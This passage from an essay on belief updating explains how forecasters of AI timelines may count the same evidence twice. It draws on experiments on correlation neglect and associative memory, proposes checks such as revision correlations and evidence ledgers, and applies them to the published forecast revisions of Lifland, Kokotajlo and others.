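Excess movement is the difference between two quantities, and one might hope to identify the error by looking at them separately. Augenblick and Rabin compare each biased forecaster with a rational one who starts at 50% and sees the same signals, before anyone learns the outcome:

| Error | Movement compared with a rational forecaster | Fall in uncertainty compared with a rational forecaster |
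|---|---|---|
| Overreaction | Larger | Larger |
| Underreaction | Smaller | Smaller |
| Base-rate neglect | Larger | Smaller |
| Strong confirmation bias (α above 2) | Smaller | Larger |

The last two rows hold only after enough signals have arrived. Each error has its own combination, so the method works well in a laboratory, where the researcher knows the signals and can calculate what a rational forecaster would have done.

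Without that knowledge, the same two numbers are consistent with different errors. Suppose a forecaster's average movement over many open questions is 0.12 and her uncertainty falls by an average of 0.10. If the evidence should have lowered her uncertainty by 0.08, both figures are too large, and she overreacts. If the evidence should have lowered it by 0.11, she moved too much but learned too little, which indicates base-rate neglect. To tell which error she made, an analyst would have to know how much a rational person would have learned from a year of AI news.

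Waiting for the outcomes doesn't help either, because the total fall in uncertainty then depends only on the first belief. A rational forecaster and a biased one who start from the same belief have the same total fall, and can differ only in how much their beliefs move.

Delayed recounting produces a distinct pattern, in which movement and the fall in uncertainty are both too large, as with overreaction, but the fall in uncertainty is larger than the movement. In the example with one signal, both are 0.0625 before the outcome for a rational forecaster. For the forecaster who recounts, movement is 0.085 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.16. An analyst who knew that only one signal had arrived could see that the second step was unjustified.

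Even then, repeated counting wouldn't be the only explanation. Her odds rose from 3 to 9 in the second step. She could have multiplied them by the signal's likelihood ratio again, or squared them, which is what α = 2 means in a period without news. Her beliefs are 50%, 75% and 90% whether she recounted the signal or grew more attached to her own opinion.

Augenblick and Rabin suspect that one could tell the errors apart without knowing much about the evidence, by comparing how beliefs move at different times or in different situations. With a steady stream of signals, for example, an overreacting forecaster eventually settles near 0% or 100%, while one with base-rate neglect keeps fluctuating. This is harder to apply to AI because the news is less steady. A forecaster whose beliefs still fluctuate after five years may be forgetting old evidence or may be receiving conflicting evidence.

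### Reports that share a source

Experiments show that people count evidence more than once when several reports share a source. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2013), 140 participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. Everyone saw A's estimate directly and received three reports from intermediaries. For one group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates of B, C and D unchanged. For the other group, each intermediary reported the average of A's estimate and one other computer's.

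In one round the four computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0. The first group saw those numbers, and the second saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because someone who knows that 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number can work out that the other number is 9. The best estimate was the average of the original four, 7.75. Averaging the second group's numbers gives 9.88, because A's 12 then gets 62.5% of the weight and each of the other estimates gets 12.5%, instead of 25% each.

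The median answer was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second. The true number was 10, so in that round the error brought the second group's median closer to it. Participants did ten rounds with different numbers. The second group's median was off in the predicted direction in all ten, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant in nine. The instructions explained the arrangement in detail, and participants had to calculate some of the intermediaries' reports before they started.

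The researchers later ran more versions of the experiment, most of them with about 47 people per group. They scored each person from 0 (fully accounting for the shared source) to 1 (treating all four reports as independent). The online appendix by Enke and Zimmermann gives these median scores:

| Version | Reports share a source | Independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Triple the payment for accuracy | 0.65 | 0.02 |
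| Different set-up, with a stated starting distribution | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trading in a market, with feedback each round | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Simpler information | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A score of 0.68 means giving computer A about half the total weight. Higher payments and practice made almost no difference. Feedback and competition didn't remove the error in the market version either, where prices were too high when A's estimate was relatively high and too low when it was relatively low. Participants varied a lot. When Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with two types of participant to the baseline and high-payment data, about 17% made almost no error and the other 83% had an average score of about 0.8.

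The simpler version matters most for deciding whether AI forecasters are likely to make this mistake, because the typical participant handled the shared source correctly once the information was simple enough. In the published version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) attribute the error largely to complexity and find that drawing people's attention to the correlation improved their answers. AI forecasters have no diagram showing which commentators relied on the same benchmark result, so in this respect their task is harder than the one most participants got wrong. But participants with higher cognitive ability made smaller errors, and a professional forecaster may habitually ask where a claim came from.

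In another experiment, closer to everyday reading, participants read two newspaper articles, each reporting a different research institute's forecast, and then estimated Germany's economic growth in 2012. The articles made it easy to see that the forecasts were correlated, but participants still partly treated them as independent.

None of these experiments measured excess movement. Participants gave one estimate per round instead of revising a probability over time, and their estimates were correct on average because A's estimate was as likely to be too high as too low. Counting A's estimate repeatedly made their answers follow it too closely. A forecaster who reads ten reactions to every major model release could likewise be right on average and still move too far after each release.

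### New signals that recall old ones

A forecaster can count old evidence again only if it comes back to mind. In *Associative Memory and Belief Formation*, Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann (2022) tested whether a new signal reminds people of earlier ones.

The 100 participants each judged 14 imaginary companies, which were equally likely to be good or bad. Each piece of news was correct 65% of the time. In the first part, participants saw up to four pieces of news per company and estimated the probability that the company was good. They then spent eight minutes typing letters and numbers as a distraction. In the second part, they saw one more piece of news about each company and gave a new probability, which was supposed to take all the news into account.

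Every piece of news came with a short story and a picture, such as a successful advertising campaign and a photo of the celebrity in it. For half of the companies, all the good news shared one story and picture, and all the bad news shared another. For the other half, each piece of news had a different story and picture. Participants knew that the stories gave no further information about the company's quality, and that each repeat of a story was still a separate piece of news.

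If at least one earlier piece of news matched the latest one, repeating the stories increased the latest one's effect on beliefs by over 80%. This increase grew with the number of matching pieces. If none matched, repeating the stories made no difference. In a betting market with groups of three, prices reacted about twice as strongly to the latest news when the stories repeated.

In the two-exponent model, a new belief depends only on the old belief and the new signal. Here it also depended on which signals had produced the old belief. Two people at 50% could react differently to the same good news if one had seen two pieces of good news and two of bad, and the other had seen none.

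The participants may have produced this result without counting any piece of news twice. Someone who saw two good and two bad pieces of news would start the second part at 50%, and one more good piece should take her to 65%. If that piece reminds her of the two earlier good ones, and she has forgotten the two bad ones, she counts three good pieces once each and goes to 86%.

A separate experiment with 70 people supports this explanation. Enke and colleagues asked them how many good and bad pieces of news they remembered about each company. Repeating the stories helped them remember earlier news that matched the latest piece, but had no significant effect on their memory of news that didn't match.

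An AI forecaster who has published a 50% forecast can start from that number, which already reflects everything she had seen, instead of rebuilding it from memory. But if an impressive new model reminds her of two earlier impressive models, and she updates from 50% on all three, she counts the earlier two twice. If each of the three is as informative as a piece of news in the experiment, she also ends at 86%. Her published forecasts would match those of someone who started again from memory and forgot the disappointing models.

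## How to check an AI forecaster's record for repeated counting

Published probabilities alone usually don't show whether a forecaster has counted the same evidence twice. Four checks can help, and it makes sense to start with the one that needs only the published record before those that need the forecaster's reasons or cooperation.

### Whether one revision predicts the next

A forecaster who counts the same signal again later revises twice in the same direction. The forecaster who went from 50% to 75% on a favourable signal, and then to 90% on recounting it, made changes of +0.25 and +0.15, which multiply to 0.0375. After an unfavourable signal both changes are negative, so their product is the same. For a rational forecaster, the product of two successive changes averages zero.

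Economists have long used this check on fixed-event forecasts, which are repeated forecasts of one quantity, such as economic growth in a given year. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, pooled revisions across events to make the test more powerful when there are few forecasts. An analyst studying one AI forecaster will usually have to pool changes across events too, again grouping them by date.

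This check has an advantage over excess movement because delayed recounts have the same sign on both sides of 50%. The forecaster who counted one report three times went from 5% to 30% on catastrophe and from 60% to 92% on AGI, and the excess movement from her recounts nearly cancelled across the two questions. The products of her successive changes add up to 0.013 on catastrophe and 0.023 on AGI, so pooling the questions makes the error easier to see.

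The movement test is better, though, for the errors that Augenblick and Rabin simulated. The table shows how often each test rejected rational updating with 100 sequences.

| Simulated error | Movement test | Correlation with the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaction (exponent 1.2 on each signal) | 62% | 14% |
| Underreaction (exponent 0.85 on each signal) | 63% | 14% |
| Base-rate neglect (exponent 0.95 on the old odds) | 70% | 24% |
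| Confirmation bias (exponent 1.2 on the old odds) | 100% | 87% |

They didn't simulate delayed recounting. Confirmation bias is the closest of the four, since it can produce the same beliefs as a recount.

An ordinary correlation test isn't suitable, because beliefs move less when they are close to 0% or 100%. In the same simulations, it wrongly rejected 67% of samples of 100 rational sequences. The analyst should instead regress each change on the previous one, with standard errors that allow for unequal variances. Leaving out the final step to 0% or 100% also helps. The forecaster at 90% falls by 15 points on average when she learns the outcome. Multiplying that fall by her previous change gives −0.0225, which would cancel more than half of the 0.0375.

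A positive correlation can also come from the opposite mistake, reacting too weakly to a signal. Someone might go to 63% when 75% would be right, and later evidence will tend to move her the rest of the way. A bad starting belief can have the same effect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all underestimated the speed of AI progress over the previous 18 months. People who made that mistake had good reason to revise in the same direction several times.

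The check also doesn't catch every kind of repeated counting. A forecaster who counts the signal twice in a single update goes straight from 50% to 90%, and her next change tends to be a fall, so her successive changes would be negatively correlated.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* applies the check to about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. The blogger Scott Alexander had noticed that one forecast about a war fell almost every day, and wondered whether out-of-date predictions were slowing the average's fall. Across all the questions, however, a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next. This pattern was strongest on questions with few predictions, which suggests noise. Questions with the most predictions had a slight positive correlation between one day's change and the next, roughly 0.1 judged by eye, but it disappeared over two days.

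Those figures describe a crowd, whose median can drift because its members update on different days. For one person, noise is the bigger worry. Reporting errors with a standard deviation of five points lower the average product of consecutive changes by 0.0025. A repeated five-point change would raise it by the same amount, so the noise could completely hide the repeated counting.

The Metaculus analysis was right not to use log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), because a rational forecaster can expect her log-odds to change even when she expects no change in her probability. The forecaster at 20% who is waiting for a laboratory's result has log-odds of −1.39 now and expects −1.89 afterwards, although her expected probability stays at 20%.

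### An evidence ledger

An evidence ledger is a dated list of everything that changed a forecaster's mind. Each entry should contain:

- the evidence and its original source
- the forecaster's probability before and after
- the likelihood ratio
- how probable the evidence already was, given the earlier entries, both if the event will happen and if it won't

The last item guards against repeated counting, because the likelihood ratio should come from those two probabilities. If a podcast only retells a result already in the ledger, the forecaster could have predicted its contents whether or not the event will happen, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is also 1.

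Most AI news is partly new and partly a repeat of earlier news. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then five models come out that all lie on one fast trend. The first release had a 60% chance of being that good if the milestone will arrive in time and a 20% chance if it won't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. After seeing it, she should expect the next release to stay on the trend, with a chance of, say, 90% if the milestone will arrive in time and 75% if it won't, so the second release's ratio is only 1.2.

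| After release | Ratio of 3 every time | Ratio of 3, then 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 3 | 75% | 32% |
| 4 | 90% | 37% |
| 5 | 96% | 41% |

The forecaster in the middle column updates only once on each release, but she mistakenly judges each one as if she had not seen the others, so she counts the trend five times.

Releases on one trend can provide only limited evidence, however many there are. Suppose they matter only because they reveal whether progress is on a fast trend, and a fast trend is eight times as likely if the milestone will arrive in time as if it won't. Even certainty about the fast trend would then justify a total likelihood ratio of only 8, which raises a probability of 10% to 47%. A forecaster who applies a ratio of 3 to each of five releases reaches a total of 243, far above that limit.

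Disappointing releases should also count for more once the forecaster expects the trend to continue. A fifth release below the trend has a 10% chance if the milestone will arrive and a 25% chance if it won't, so its ratio is 0.4 and it would lower her forecast from 37% to 19%. If a ledger has many entries for releases that met expectations and no sign that a disappointing one would have lowered the forecast, its ratios are probably wrong.

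A ledger can separate errors that look identical in the probabilities. An overreaction appears as one entry with too large a ratio, while evidence counted twice appears as two entries with the same source. The ratios should also multiply to the factor by which the published odds changed. For example, Greenblatt's cut from 25% to 15% implies a combined ratio of 0.53. If the ratios in his entries multiplied to 0.8, something he hadn't recorded must have moved him too.

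The weakness is that the forecaster supplies the numbers. Someone who writes the ledger after revising can choose ratios that justify the revision, and people often can't remember what persuaded them.

### Committing to a response in advance

A forecaster will find it harder to adjust the ratios afterwards if she writes down what she expects the next result to be, and how she'll respond to it, before it arrives. Before the fifth release, the forecaster at 37% could write that there's an 81% chance of a release on the trend, which would move her to 41%, and a 19% chance of a weaker one, which would move her to 19%. Weighted by their chances, these average to about 37%, her present forecast, as they should. If she goes to 41% on the day and to 50% after two weeks of commentary, she has to say what she learned in those two weeks.

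Greenblatt's 2025 revision comes fairly close to this. In the August post for Redwood Research, he recalled having seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which he said might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was actually doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, and there were no very large jumps, so he lowered his forecast.

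A full advance commitment would also have included the probability of the fast result and his new forecast if it came. If he had given the fast result a 25% chance, then a plan to lower his forecast from 25% to 15% without it requires a plan to raise the forecast to 55% with it. A forecaster who finds 55% absurd has either planned too large a fall or underestimated the chance of the fast result.

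Recorded predictions show how surprising a result was, even if the forecaster hadn't planned how to respond to it. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the median was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Anyone who had predicted both medians should have a far larger ledger entry for revenue than for FrontierMath.

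A result that a forecaster expected can still be informative if people with other views expected something else. In this survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the rest, but both groups were about equally accurate. That suggests the year's results gave neither group much reason to move towards the other's view.

### Restating old evidence

The most direct check is to rewrite an old item from the ledger in unfamiliar words and ask the forecaster for a probability before and after it reads the new version. Since the forecaster has already counted the item, the probability shouldn't move. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI forecasters.

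A forecaster who is shown old evidence again may change a forecast for reasons other than counting the evidence twice. The forecaster may have forgotten it, may reasonably learn something from the fact that a new writer finds it important, or may think harder when asked a second time. The analyst should therefore mix old items that point in each direction with new items and irrelevant text. The test also needs more than a few items. If careless reporting gives each probability an error of five points, the change between two reports has a standard deviation of about seven. An average shift of three points in the direction of the old evidence would then only just reach significance with 22 items.

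An uncontrolled version of this took place in November 2026, when many people shortened their timelines after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

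The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought people should have known already. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that the finding agreed with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Nine days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asked whether people had really needed to hear it from METR before believing the companies, and suggested that many were making up for earlier failures to update.

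That would make the November revisions a late correction of underreaction. But someone who had believed the companies in the summer, and moved again when METR agreed with them, may have counted the same acceleration twice. Someone who had doubted the companies, because they have reasons to exaggerate, was right to move once outsiders had looked at internal data. A ledger would make it easy to tell these people apart, because someone who had given the companies' statements a ratio of 3 would have much less left to count than someone who had given them 1.2.

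### Reasons that Lifland and Kokotajlo have given

Few forecasters have published a ledger, but the AI Futures Project has given reasons for many of its members' revisions in its history of their forecasts and in its 2026 updates. An outsider can look for inputs those reasons share, but can't tell how much weight each reason had because the likelihood ratios are missing.

| Revision | Reasons given | Possible overlap |
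|---|---|---|
| Lifland, January 2024 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps more thought about Ajeya Cotra's update | Cotra may have reacted to progress he had already counted |
| Lifland, mid-2024 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines | Their views may rest on evidence he already had |
| Lifland, December 2024 and April 2025 | Early, then later versions of the group's timelines model | The later versions probably repeat much of the early ones |
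| Kokotajlo, August and November 2025 | A conversation with Greenblatt, then progress slower than in *AI 2027* | Both may refer to the same lack of large jumps |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons, and how impressive the model Claude Opus 4.6 was | Opus 4.6 contributes to both |

For January 2024, Lifland wrote that he was perhaps "further digesting" a revision that Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, had made to her own timelines. He was counting her revision twice if he had already counted it in full, but if he had counted only part of it, he was finishing an update he should have made earlier. His uncertainty about the reason is a good argument for keeping a ledger.

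The people with shorter timelines probably included Kokotajlo. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled writing the first draft of the scenario in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, whose median was then 2027. Kokotajlo's intuition at the time was that AI was already very good at most things and mainly needed training on long tasks. A year later the influence went the other way, and Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him.

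When colleagues update on each other's views, each may hear back some of their own earlier opinion. This doesn't seem to have pushed both Kokotajlo and Lifland towards ever shorter timelines, because Lifland's argument made Kokotajlo's timeline longer.

The April 2026 revision is easier to examine because the AI Futures Project listed the changes to its forecasting model. Opus 4.6 was one of the AI models added to the time-horizon data, and the new data contributed to Kokotajlo's view that the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The total revision was about a year and a half.

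One AI model can justify changing both the doubling time and the time horizon needed to automate coding. If Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than its time horizon suggested, a shorter horizon might be enough to automate coding, and that is separate from the evidence about doubling time. But if it impressed the forecaster because it could complete long tasks, he had already counted that in the doubling time. The published explanation is too short to tell which was the case.

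### Three methods that agreed

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by separately extrapolating METR's time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers). The three dates were similar, which they called a somewhat encouraging sign. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had independently produced similar dates, and became somewhat more confident.

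The three methods start from different data: tests of AI models, customers' payments and, for uplift, surveys and researchers' estimates. But each one sets the level of capability that an Automated Coder requires, and the same forecasting model then calculates when AI will reach it. If progress in that model is too fast, all three dates will be too early. The revenue method and Kokotajlo's estimate of the growth in uplift both use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

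He chose the inputs for all three methods himself, and some of them drew on the same people. His figure for present uplift took account of a private estimate by Greenblatt. His doubling time for uplift was longer than Anthropic's employee surveys implied, partly because he deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland. A fourth comparison, between real events and the *AI 2027* scenario, also gave a similar date, but one of the things it measured was uplift.

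If the errors of the three methods have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, the formula for correlated observations implies that together they carry as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25 independent methods. Their agreement is also less surprising, because methods that share errors tend to agree even when they are wrong. The 0.7 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the actual correlation.

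Kokotajlo has a reasonable defence. He guessed the parameters before the group calculated the dates, so he didn't keep adjusting the inputs to make the answers match. The group also acknowledged that its members might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and disclosed that Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters. In response to the agreement, Kokotajlo only became slightly more confident than the model and moved his date one month earlier to reflect the comparison with *AI 2027*. If he counted shared inputs more than once, it had little effect on his forecast.

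Both men have also revised in both directions, mostly towards later dates in 2025 and earlier dates in 2026. A forecaster who counted only the news that favoured short timelines wouldn't have done that. These reversals are weaker evidence against delayed recounting, which produces runs of revisions in one direction. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier four times up to 2022, then later four times, then earlier three times in 2026. That is two reversals in ten opportunities, and if a fair coin decided each direction, two or fewer would occur about 5% of the time. But a rational forecaster's median needn't move like a series of coin flips, the event being forecast changed several times, and some of the steps are so small that they may be rounding.

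### The November update and what came after it

Lifland and colleagues said METR's assessment contributed more than anything else to their November revision. They calculated that it implied AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. A result that improbable can justify a large revision, so the size of the change is not a sign of repeated counting.

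Its strength depends on how accurate METR's estimate is. Lorica reports that the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. One method in the November update keeps only the runs of the group's model that match the estimate of 1.7. If the true figure is lower, that method overreacts, even though it counts METR's assessment only once.

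The update lists six methods, which overlap more than August's three did. Most of them predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. One is a simplified version of the group's model. Two use people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and another extrapolates Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated. METR's team also drew on Anthropic's employee surveys, about 15 interviews and internal performance data. Much of this would go under one heading in a ledger, as evidence about how fast work was going at one company in 2026.

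Outsiders can't complete that ledger because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so they can't tell how much of it the company had already published.

Two later publications would need separate entries. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presented METR's tests of publicly available models. Anyone who had just updated on METR's assessment of Anthropic should already have expected rapid improvement, so the conclusion in the title warrants a ratio not far above 1. Surprising individual results could warrant a higher one.

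Then Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by six weeks. On 1 December, Lifland estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Since the group's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, the delay should be recorded separately, as evidence about whether that assumption will hold.
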